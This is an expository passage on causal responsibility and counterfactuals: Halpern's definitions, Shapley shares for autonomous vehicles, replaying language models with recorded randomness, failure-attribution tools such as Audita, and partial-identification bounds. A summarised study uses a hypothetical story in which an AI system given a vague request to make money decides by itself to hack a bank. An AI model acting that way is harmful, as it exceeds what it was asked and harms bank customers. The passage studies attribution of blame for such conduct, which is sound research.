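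A simple model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters. The bottle shatters if either throws. Suzy and Billy play identical roles in this model, so each throw is part of a cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

A richer model adds variables for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not actually hit, and if that is held fixed, the bottle would have stayed intact if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is an actual cause. The same reasoning doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock would have hit whatever he did. Her degree of responsibility rises to 1 and his falls to 0.

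The two models predict the same outcome for the bottle for every combination of throws, so no experiment on throwing could support one over the other. A slow-motion film would show whose rock arrived first, but the simple model has no variable for this.

The argument for giving Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1 relies on a strange scenario, in which she doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out such scenarios, in which case her degree of responsibility returns to 1/2. The choice also affects blame. In a variant of the story, Suzy thinks four situations equally likely before she throws: the bottle is already broken, the rocks will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy hasn't thrown. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her blame, which is their average, is 5/8. Without the strange scenario, her responsibility when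 her rock hits first drops to 1/2, which lowers her blame to 1/2.

In this story, the extra variables record a real event that the simple model left out. Halpern also gives an example in which an extra variable adds no information. Lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Suppose we add a variable, "match only", which is true if the match fell and there was no lightning, and say that the forest burns if there is lightning or "match only" is true. The forest burns in exactly the same cases as before, but the arsonist is no longer a cause under the new model.

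| Equation for the fire | Lightning | Arsonist |
|---|---|---|
| L or M | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| L or "match only" | Cause | Not a cause |
| M or "lightning only" | Not a cause | Cause |
| "Lightning only" or "match only" or "both" | Cause | Cause |

In the second row, "match only" is false in the actual case because there was lightning. If we hold it false and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause. Removing the match makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed. The same reasoning applies to the third row, with the lightning and the match swapped.

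Halpern regards this as a strength of the definition, since the variables reflect what we want to know about the fire. That is reasonable for a forester who has already decided to study lightning, but in a trial the defence would prefer the second row and the prosecution the third, without either making a false claim about how fires start.

### Choosing the variables well

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) propose criteria for a good model in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. They hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once somebody has chosen them, the world determines the right equations. Asked what caused a car crash, a traffic engineer might point to the design of the road, a sociologist to the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist to his recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all these answers reasonable.

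One criterion is that the model needs enough variables to tell rival causes apart. A lawyer who argues that one gunman's bullet, not another's, killed the victim might show that the fatal bullet entered from the left. A model of the shooting then needs a variable for the side the bullet entered from, just as a model of the bottle needs one for whose rock hit it. The verdict should also stay the same as the modeller adds variables. Under the earlier definitions of a cause, which Halpern and Hitchcock use, the arsonist is a cause in the first model of the fire, stops being one when we add "match only", and becomes one again when we add the other two variables. This instability is a good reason to distrust the second model, and the prosecution could point it out. But Halpern and Hitchcock say that nobody has fully worked out when verdicts remain stable.

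The verdict also depends on which amounts the model allows each company to have dumped. Suppose it takes 80 kg of pollutant to kill the fish, and one company dumped 100 kg while another dumped 60 kg. The larger polluter is clearly a cause. Under the earlier definitions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped 50 kg, because the smaller one's 60 kg would then have been decisive, but not if the larger one could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the smaller polluter is not a cause in either case, but Halpern is not sure this is right, since the law would typically hold it partly responsible.

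Halpern and Hitchcock also warn against variables that are logically connected. Saying "hello" is not a cause of saying "hello" loudly, although nobody can do the second without the first. The values of a single variable, however, should exclude each other. If a modeller used one variable for whose rock hits the bottle, the model would leave out the possibilities that both rocks hit or neither does, and Suzy's throw would no longer count as a cause.

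These criteria eliminate bad models, but Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that they usually leave more than one acceptable model. A further refinement gives the modeller even more freedom by ranking possible scenarios by how normal they are. Only scenarios at least as normal as what actually happened then count as evidence of causation. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so by the but-for test all 100 caused him to stay ill. Since doctors don't normally treat other doctors' patients, the ranking leaves only the assigned doctor as a cause.

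Halpern and Hitchcock raise the objection to their own account that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual events as more normal than every alternative. They answer that psychology and law limit what can reasonably count as normal, through norms such as what usually happens, what morality or an institution's rules require, and how a part is supposed to function. But these norms can conflict. Suppose that the Waymo car would have missed the girl in Santa Monica if it had approached at 10 mph, and that most drivers pass the school at about 17 mph. Approaching at 10 mph can be used to show that the car's speed caused the collision if "normal" means what a careful driver does, but not if it means what is usual, because 10 mph is then less normal than what the car did. Waymo and Koopman's dispute over the baseline would therefore recur as a dispute over how to rank the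 alternatives.

### Two vehicles on an icy road

A verdict on one agent also requires an assumption about what the others would have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) illustrates this with two autonomous vehicles approaching a junction on a slippery road. If vehicle 1 brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and if vehicle 2 brakes, it has a 0.6 chance. They crash only if neither stops. In the actual scenario, neither brakes, so a crash is certain.

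Mu and Najib divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member of a team with their average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. They keep fixed what some of the vehicles actually did and assume that the rest do their best to prevent a crash.

| Held to not braking | Braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
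| Both | Neither | 1 |
| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Vehicle 1's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if vehicle 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The Shapley value averages the two increases, and does the same for vehicle 2:

Vehicle 1: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Vehicle 2: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

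The shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 belongs to nobody, because that much risk would have remained even if both had braked. Vehicle 1 bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. If vehicle 2 had been certain to stop, the shares would have been 0.40 and 0.60.

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.6 assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful for two vehicles on the same ice. Let q be the chance that both would fail to stop. The Fréchet bounds allow any q from 0 to 0.2. Replacing 0.12 with q gives shares of 0.7 − q/2 for vehicle 1 and 0.3 − q/2 for vehicle 2. If only one of the two roads is ever icy at a time, q could be 0 and the shares 0.70 and 0.30. If vehicle 2 would fail to stop whenever vehicle 1 would, q is 0.2 and the shares are 0.60 and 0.20. Vehicle 1 always has the larger share, but a rule penalising any share above a quarter would apply to vehicle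 2 in the first case and not in the second.

Engineers could test this dependence by closing the junction on icy mornings, making both vehicles brake, and counting how often both slide through. They could not test a pure coupling, because it links what one vehicle would do under hard braking and under gentle braking at the same moment, and they can observe only one of these.

The dependence matters much more if vehicle 1 had braked and slid while vehicle 2 had not braked at all. Would braking have saved vehicle 2? Vehicle 1's slide is now evidence about the ice, and abduction has to take it into account. The chance that vehicle 2 would have failed as well is q/0.2, so the chance that it would have stopped is 1 − q/0.2. That is 0.4 if the failures are independent, but it is 1 if q is 0, and 0 if q is 0.2. Vehicle 2's failure to brake either certainly caused the crash or certainly made no difference.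 (An audit by re-execution could show what the vehicles' software would have decided, but not whether the tyres would have gripped. Real vehicles also make many decisions in a row, which calls for bounds designed for sequential decisions.)

The assumption that everyone else would have tried to prevent the crash is harder to defend. Mu and Najib justify it by saying that a crash is an outcome the agents would, in retrospect, prefer to avoid. But their vehicles also want to save time, which is presumably why neither braked. We could instead assume that vehicles on such roads brake only half the time, independently of each other. The chance of a crash is then 0.8 if we fix only vehicle 1 as not braking, 0.6 if we fix only vehicle 2, and 0.48 if we fix neither. The shares fall to 0.36 and 0.16, a far larger change than the ice made. Even if we counted how often vehicles brake, we still would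 not know whether bad habits should reduce anyone's responsibility.

Other accounts make different assumptions about how the other agents behave. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions are a cause, in Halpern's sense, exactly when the group could have prevented the outcome while everyone else behaved as the model prescribes. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter condition, under which an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Neither vehicle on the ice had such an action, so neither is responsible under this condition.

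| Assumption about the other vehicle | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not brake, as in fact happened | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| It brakes | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Average of the two (Mu and Najib) | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| It might do anything (Jiang and Naumov) | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Jiang and Naumov call the last result a responsibility gap, an undesirable outcome for which no single agent is responsible. In their example, a prisoner can escape execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If both refuse and he later turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved him alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a degree of 1/2. The stricter definition can also hold a surprising person responsible. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop hit him from behind. By this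 definition the uncle was responsible and the lorry driver was not, because only the uncle could have avoided the collision, by driving on.

Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame suggests a better way to choose between the rows, based on what each vehicle expected the other to do. The first row gives a vehicle's blame if it knew the other would not brake, the second if it was sure the other would, and Mu and Najib's average if it thought both equally likely. If vehicle 2 had faced a stop sign, vehicle 1 could reasonably have expected it to brake, while vehicle 2 should have expected vehicle 1 to drive on. Their blame would then be 0.48 and 0.40, much closer than the Shapley shares. The rules of the road would partly replace Mu and Najib's assumption about everyone's good intentions.

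### How people assign causes

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how people judge causation without a formal model. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility. More recent experiments on AI suggest that people also respond to factors the measure doesn't include.

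*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. Everyone read a story in which a human user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that agent's contribution. A low rating on this counterfactual question means the participant judged the contribution necessary.

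The fourth study compared two versions of the story, each with a user, the AI system and its developer. In the first, the user explicitly orders the system to break into the bank, and the developer has released the system despite finding in tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the second, the user only asks the system to "generate money quickly" and goes shopping, the system itself decides on the hack, and the developer has failed to test it properly. After exclusions, 81 people had read the first version and 78 the second. Their average ratings were as follows, with the explicit order first and the vague request second.

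| Agent | Cause | Blame | Likelihood of the outcome without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 → 38 | 88 → 36 | 59 → 57 |
| AI system | 54 → 73 | 49 → 68 | 24 → 19 |
| Developer | 78 → 82 | 78 → 82 | 29 → 28 |

The causal and blame ratings of the user and the AI system changed significantly between the versions, but none of the counterfactual ratings did. The user's causal rating fell by 48 points, while ratings of what would have happened without him changed by about one. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a change, but the confidence interval for the user's counterfactual rating extends to a change of only about ten points.

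On a straightforward reading of the story, the hack required the user's request, the system's actions and the developer's release. That makes each a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 in both versions, so the measure predicts no change between them. Norms and intentions are a more likely explanation, since the user sets out to commit a crime in only one version. The study cannot isolate their effect, because the versions also differ in what the developer did and whether the user supervised the system.

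Swapping the roles in the third study gave similar results. When one agent explicitly ordered the other to hack the bank, the agent who gave the order received an average causal rating of 82 if human and 56 if an AI. The agent who carried it out received 84 if human and 62 if an AI. The counterfactual ratings for each role did not differ significantly.

Causal and counterfactual judgments do not always separate, however. In the second study, which had no developer, changing the explicit order to a vague request lowered the user's causal rating from 82 to 51 and raised his counterfactual rating from 23 to 41. Participants seemed to think him both less of a cause and less necessary. Comparing the second study with the fourth shows the opposite separation. When the order was explicit, the user's counterfactual rating was 23 without a developer in the story and 59 with one, but his causal rating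 hardly differed. Perhaps participants thought that if a developer knowingly released such a system, somebody else would eventually have misused it.

When the request was vague, the presence of a developer also reduced the user's causal rating from 51 to 38, without significantly changing the AI system's. Jurors might therefore be more or less receptive to a company's argument that its customer caused the damage depending on how much they hear about the company's own testing, even if their view of what would have happened without the customer stays the same.

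## Replaying an AI system with its recorded randomness

Unlike a patient's illness, a program can be run again under the same conditions. A program that makes random choices usually takes them from a generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long stream of numbers that look random. If the developer stores the seed, an auditor can reproduce the stream, change one input or action, and see what the program would have done instead. The random numbers are background variables, so the auditor can perform abduction by recovering them from the stored seed.

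Replaying the system with its recorded randomness removes much of the guesswork about the software's own decisions. Some choice of background explanation remains, because the program also needs a rule for turning random numbers into choices. That rule is a coupling, because it determines which choice under one input goes with which choice under another.

### One refusal, two replays

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network gives every token a probability based on the text so far, and a routine called the sampler randomly picks one using those probabilities. Suppose a lender's language model answers each loan application with a single token, which is "a" to refer it to a human, "b" to refuse it or "c" to approve it. The model refuses an applicant, who asks what the model would have done if the prompt had given a different nationality.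 The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Prompt | a (refer) | b (refuse) | c (approve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Altered | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With fresh random numbers, the model would refuse the altered application 30% of the time, which is the interventional answer. To get the counterfactual answer, the lender has to reuse the random numbers from the applicant's case, and the result depends on the sampler.

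Inverse-CDF sampling divides a line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function, the running total of the probabilities.) The sampler draws one number U, equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. With the tokens in the order a, b, c, the stretches are as follows.

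| Prompt | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Altered | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |

The model produced b, so U was between 0.4 and 0.7. Under the altered prompt, every value in that range produces c, so the model would certainly have approved her.

Gumbel-max sampling gives each token t its own random number G and picks the token with the highest score,

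log pₜ + Gₜ,

where pₜ is the token's probability. The G's are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which a value below x has probability exp(−exp(−x)).

This is easier to picture as a race. Let Eₜ = exp(−Gₜ), which has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The token with the highest score is then the one with the smallest Eₜ/pₜ. If Eₜ is the random distance a token has to run and pₜ is its speed, then Eₜ/pₜ is its finishing time. A token's chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of all the speeds, which equals pₜ because the probabilities sum to 1.

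A replay keeps the distances and changes the speeds. Token b runs at 0.3 in both races, while a slows from 0.4 to 0.1 and c speeds up from 0.3 to 0.6. To win both races, b has to beat each rival at its faster speed, which has probability

0.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 3/13.

We know that b won the actual race, which had probability 3/10. The chance that it would have won the altered race too is therefore

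3/13 ÷ 3/10 = 10/13,

or about 77%. The other 3/13 goes entirely to c, because a had already lost to b and would now be slower.

By the "more likely than not" standard, her refusal depended on the nationality in the prompt under inverse-CDF sampling but not under Gumbel-max. Both samplers give every answer its correct probability for every prompt, so no one could tell from statistics on the lender's decisions which sampler was used.

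Even the order of the tokens can change the result. In the order b, a, c, token b occupies the interval from 0 to 0.3 under both prompts, so with inverse-CDF sampling the system would certainly have refused her again. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) objects to inverse-CDF sampling because its results depend on this arbitrary order.

An engineer can look up which sampler the lender used. If it was inverse-CDF in the order a, b, c, then the same random number would have led to an approval. But the applicant's complaint probably should not depend on this fact. The lender could turn a finding of discrimination into a finding of fair treatment by reordering the vocabulary before launch, without changing anyone's chance of a loan. The rise in the chance of approval from 30% to 60% is the same under every sampler, and is better evidence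 of how the model treats nationality.

### Why researchers favour Gumbel-max

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built a replay tool around Gumbel-max sampling. It saves the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes far less memory than saving a random number for every word in the vocabulary. They chose Gumbel-max because it has counterfactual stability, which means the replay switches to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one. In the loan example, the replay can switch from b to c because c's probability doubled while b's stayed the same, but it can't switch from b to a.

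Ravfogel and colleagues also give a uniqueness result for samplers that add independent noise from a single distribution to every token's log-probability and pick the token with the highest total. With more than two tokens, the noise must be Gumbel for each token to keep its correct probability. This is a reason to prefer Gumbel-max only if one already accepts samplers of that form, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other stable samplers exist and may give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues also cite an argument that stability needs to be justified separately for each application.

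Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve and replayed the rest. The replay matched the original at first, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and got him back. Across 4,000 edited answers to users' questions, both Gumbel-max and inverse-CDF replays stayed closer to the original text than fresh draws did, and Gumbel-max replays stayed closest.

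They also used the tool to look for bias. Llama generated census records for 114 people with incomes, in which men and women had the same median income. In the replays, most of the men would have earned the same or less had they been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more had they been men. Apart from chance, the average change in such a test is the same for every sampler, because it is a difference between two averages. But the share of people whose income would have changed depends on the sampler, just as the share of patients harmed by a treatment depends on the coupling.

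When nobody stored the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues infer them by sampling from the noise values that would have produced the observed text. They applied this method to a model they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Of 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome when replayed, and other details changed too. In one sentence, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. If the original text came from a different sampler, the inferred noise is a modelling assumption rather than a reconstruction of what happened.

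*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max always makes the observed token likelier than it would be in a fresh draw, as in the refusal's rise from 30% to 77%. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses the recovered noise to adjust how closely the new text resembles the old. This is useful for editing, but an auditor has to account for the sampler's effect on how often a changed prompt appears to make no difference.

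### Replaying a whole run

An AI agent takes many steps, calling tools and reading the results, so an auditor has to restore much more than one prompt. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 mid-run states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each one with the original seed, and had a fixed script continue the task. The restored runs still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

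The seed fixes where the random stream starts, but the saved states did not record how far the original run had advanced through it. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored that position, every replay matched. The faulty replays would have been hard to spot, because five copies of each state always agreed with one another and the final score never differed from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want auditors to replay the unedited run first and report how often it matches the original.

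An auditor also has to decide what to change in the replay. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later fails. If the auditor removes the mistake from the agent's message history but leaves the file missing, the replay tests only the effect of what the agent read. If the auditor also restores the file, it tests the effect of the whole mistake. The two replays can lead to different verdicts on whether the mistake caused the failure, even if both reuse all the recorded random numbers.

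### Judging from the log

In most methods for explaining agents' failures, a person or a language model reads the log and identifies the cause without replaying the run. The standard test of these methods is the Who&When benchmark, which *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced with failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The task is to find the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition is counterfactual, but the benchmark's correct answers come from experts' judgment of the logs.

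*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best early methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. When Du and Chen re-ran the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the best results were 51.1% for the agent and 33.7% for the step. Newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread from step to step and beats the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on hand-built systems and 4.40 on automatically generated ones. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. On 1,228 failures from Who&When and a successor benchmark, its step accuracy was 2.2 to 11.1 points higher than that of a model that simply read the whole log.

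The successor, Who&When Pro, has a firmer basis for its answers. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. Each failure is known to have depended on the inserted error, so nobody has to judge afterwards what would have happened without it. An investigator of a real accident has no successful run to start from and would have to replay the failed run with a correction.

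### Audita

Du and Chen designed their system, Audita, to make such replays usable in liability disputes. Every message between agents carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on and a statement of its intended effect. The system seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter without detection.

After an accident, Audita assigns responsibility in two steps.

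1. It discards every command whose intended effect did not occur or did not contribute to the outcome. If a supervisor halted a robot before it could carry out a dangerous order, that order drops out, much as Billy's throw would once we know that his rock never hit the bottle.
2. It tests the remaining messages with Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause and gives each participant a degree of responsibility. Required actions that nobody took, such as a missing order to halt, also count as possible causes.

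Audita then re-runs the system without each proposed cause and reports only the causes that pass this test. A participant is culpable only if it also broke a duty registered in advance, so an agent that broke no such duty can be a cause without being at fault.

The re-run is exact on what Du and Chen call a pinned system, where the model's weights, software versions and seeds are all fixed. Even then, the server must run one replay at a time, because running several together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. The language models in their experiments always chose the most likely token, so the choice of sampler did not arise, as it would in any deployment that draws tokens at random.

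On a hosted system, where an outside company runs the model and the auditor cannot fix these details, Audita repeats the run many times with and without the suspected cause. It reports the cause only if the observed risk falls by a required margin plus an allowance for chance,

2√(ln(4/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of replays of each version and α is the accepted error rate. With α at 5%, the allowance is about 30 percentage points for 100 replays and 9 for 1,000. Audita also reports how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

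Unlike an exact replay, these repeated runs show only how often the accident happens with and without a certain message, just as a drug trial shows only how often patients recover with and without the drug. If the accident happens in 60% of runs with the message and 40% of runs without it, the chance that this particular accident would not have happened without the message could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

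Missing records add another kind of uncertainty, which Audita reports as an interval. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause a collision, so each command's author has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the second command is missing from the record, Audita reports a range from 1/2 to 1 for the first command's author, because the degree is 1/2 if the second command took effect and 1 if it did not. The interval does not cover disagreement about couplings.

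Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: the system can be re-run exactly, all influence between participants passes through the recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key.

Du and Chen tested it on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. They measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones, adding up the differences across participants.

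| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the log | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without them | 0.159 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the language model because it had to name a single culprit, while in 95–98% of the failures, under Du and Chen's definition, an agent that made a mistake shared responsibility with the agent that should have caught it. Audita's advantage over the Shapley value depended on the model that ran the team. With the smallest model, the Shapley value had the lower error, 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

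In a simulated robot facility, Audita made no errors in the main tests. It blamed nobody in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". The answers used for scoring came from separate code that applied the same definitions of cause and duty as Audita. A perfect score therefore shows that Audita applies those definitions correctly, but not that a court should adopt them. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

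### Beyond the software

A replay can include only what someone recorded. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between agents outside the recorded messages, Audita could not detect about 0.16 of the responsibility. It did not assign that responsibility to other agents, but an agent it clears may still have contributed through an unlogged channel.

People are harder to replay than AI agents. Suppose a chatbot persuades a customer to make a ruinous investment. An engineer can add a warning to the chatbot's instructions and compute exactly what it would have said next, but there is no record of how the customer would have replied to that message. A second language model could play the customer, but the verdict would then depend on how cautious the simulation made him that day. A hospital could re-run the software that assigned a patient to the south ward and find that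 correcting one entry would have sent her to the north ward. Whether she would have recovered there still depends on the coupling assumed between her outcomes in the two wards.

The same problem arises in the physical world, and Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on real robots. Waymo could feed the sensor recordings from Santa Monica back into its software and check when the car would have braked under different settings. But if the car had approached at 10 mph, its cameras would have recorded a different scene, so the old recordings would be the wrong input. A simulator could generate new ones, but its designers would have to decide whether the girl would still have run out at the same moment in front of a slower car.

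## Bounds that hold under every compatible model

When a replay is impossible, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, and report the range. Statisticians call this partial identification. If the cause and the outcome have two values each, a short formula gives the range. With more outcomes, or a chain of decisions, the analyst usually needs a systematic search to find it.

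### Searching over response functions

The search works when every observed variable falls into a limited number of categories.

1. List every possible response function.
2. Give each response function an unknown probability. The probabilities must be at least zero and add up to 1.
3. Require the probabilities to reproduce the data. For example, the response functions that lead to recovery with treatment must add up to the recovery rate in the treated arm of the trial.
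4. Among all the sets of probabilities that pass, find those that make the counterfactual as small and as large as possible.

Each set that passes the third step is a compatible model, so no compatible model can give an answer outside the range.

The lender's language model had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of referring, refusing and approving under the actual prompt, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under a prompt with a different nationality. Suppose nobody knows which sampler the lender used. There are nine possible response functions, one for each pair of answers to the two prompts. The model refused the applicant, so hers is one of the three that give a refusal under the actual prompt, which have a total probability of 0.3. The function that refuses under both prompts could have all of that probability, or none of it, because the refusals under the altered prompt could all go to people the model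 actually referred. The chance that nationality made the difference to her refusal is therefore anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance that the model would have referred her under the altered prompt is at most 0.1/0.3, or 1/3, because that prompt leads to a referral only 10% of the time.

The third step can use more than experimental data. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) defines a compatible model as a joint distribution over a person's response function and the treatment that person actually received. Records of people who chose their own treatment then add further requirements that a model must meet, as the survey did in Mueller and Pearl's drug example. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly narrows the range using whatever parts of the causal graph researchers know.

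Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2022), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, showed that such a search misses nothing. The true background factors may be continuous and very complicated. But if the observed variables have finitely many values, some canonical model has the same graph and gives the same counterfactuals, and its background variables have finitely many values too. (De Lara's canonical representations are a related but different construction.)

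Background variables can need a very large number of values, which makes the bounds hard to compute. Each must have one value for every combination of response functions of the observed variables it influences. Suppose Z affects X, X affects Y, all three are binary, and one hidden factor influences them all. There are 2 possible response functions for Z, 4 for X and 4 for Y, so the hidden factor needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values. If Y had ten binary causes, Y alone would have 2^1024 response functions, a number with more than 300 digits. Some graphs also have several independent background variables. Their probabilities multiply, so the search becomes a polynomial optimisation problem instead of a linear one. Zhang and colleagues offer an approximation for large problems.

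### Chains of decisions

Many AI systems make a series of decisions, as a treatment adviser might when adjusting a patient's drugs every few hours. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. These probabilities do not depend on how the process reached its present state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a path is the sequence of states and actions that occurred.

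Transition probabilities describe what happens on average after an action, so they don't determine the coupling, which is how the outcomes of different actions are related in a single case. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (2022) computes upper and lower bounds over every mechanism compatible with those probabilities, whereas earlier work on sequences of states had assumed a single mechanism. Its example is a person who died of breast cancer after planned scans did not go ahead.

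A response function for a Markov decision process has to give the next state for every combination of state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|^(|S| × |A|) such functions, or 10^40 for ten states and four actions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that nobody has to search through them if there are no hidden common causes. Let q be the probability of the transition that occurred, and r the ordinary probability of reaching some state from a different starting state or after a different action. Given what happened, the counterfactual probability of reaching that state lies between

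max(0, (r + q − 1)/q) and min(1, r/q).

These are the Fréchet bounds divided by q. Repeating the calculation for each step of the path gives a process in which every transition has a range of probabilities. Lally and colleagues then look for the policy with the highest expected reward when every probability takes its least favourable value.

Ranges widen quickly over a sequence. If each of ten steps would have gone well with a probability between 0.8 and 1, all ten would have gone well with a probability between about 0.11 and 1. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, which they illustrate with a toy process that has three states and one action. From state 0, the process stays at 0 with probability 0.3, moves to 1 with probability 0.4 and moves to 2 with probability 0.3. From state 1, it moves to 0 with probability 0.4 and to 2 with probability 0.6. In one observed step, it moved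 from 0 to 1. The counterfactual question is where it would have gone if it had started that step in state 1.

| Method | Chance of state 0 | Chance of state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transition probabilities | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bounds without further assumptions | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Bounds with counterfactual stability | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Bounds with stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.6 |

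If we picture Gumbel-max as a race, states 0 and 2 ran equally fast and both lost to state 1, so each must have had at least the same minimum distance to run. In the altered race, state 0 is slower than state 2 and takes longer to cover that distance, which lowers its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.4/1.15, or about 0.35. Lally and colleagues find this unintuitive because the observed move gave no reason to favour either state over the other.

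### Evidence or another assumption?

Counterfactual stability comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Let p be the probabilities of the outcomes under the actual action and p′ their probabilities under the alternative. An observed outcome y may change to another possible outcome z only if

p′(z)/p(z) > p′(y)/p(y).

In the paper's example, an intervention leaves outcome 2 at 25%, lowers outcome 3 from 30% to 25% and raises outcome 4 from 20% to 50%. Inverse-CDF sampling can change an observed 2 to a 3, even though 3 has become less likely. Stability rules out that change but allows a change from 2 to 4. In the toy process, stability rules out neither of the other states, because the observed outcome, state 1, cannot occur from the new starting point and both other states have therefore become more likely relative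 to it.

Only counterfactual monotonicity narrows the bounds there. Under this condition, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily would be, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot become more likely. The process could have moved to state 0 or state 2 but did neither, so their counterfactual chances can't exceed 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. Since the two chances must add up to 1, they must equal those limits.

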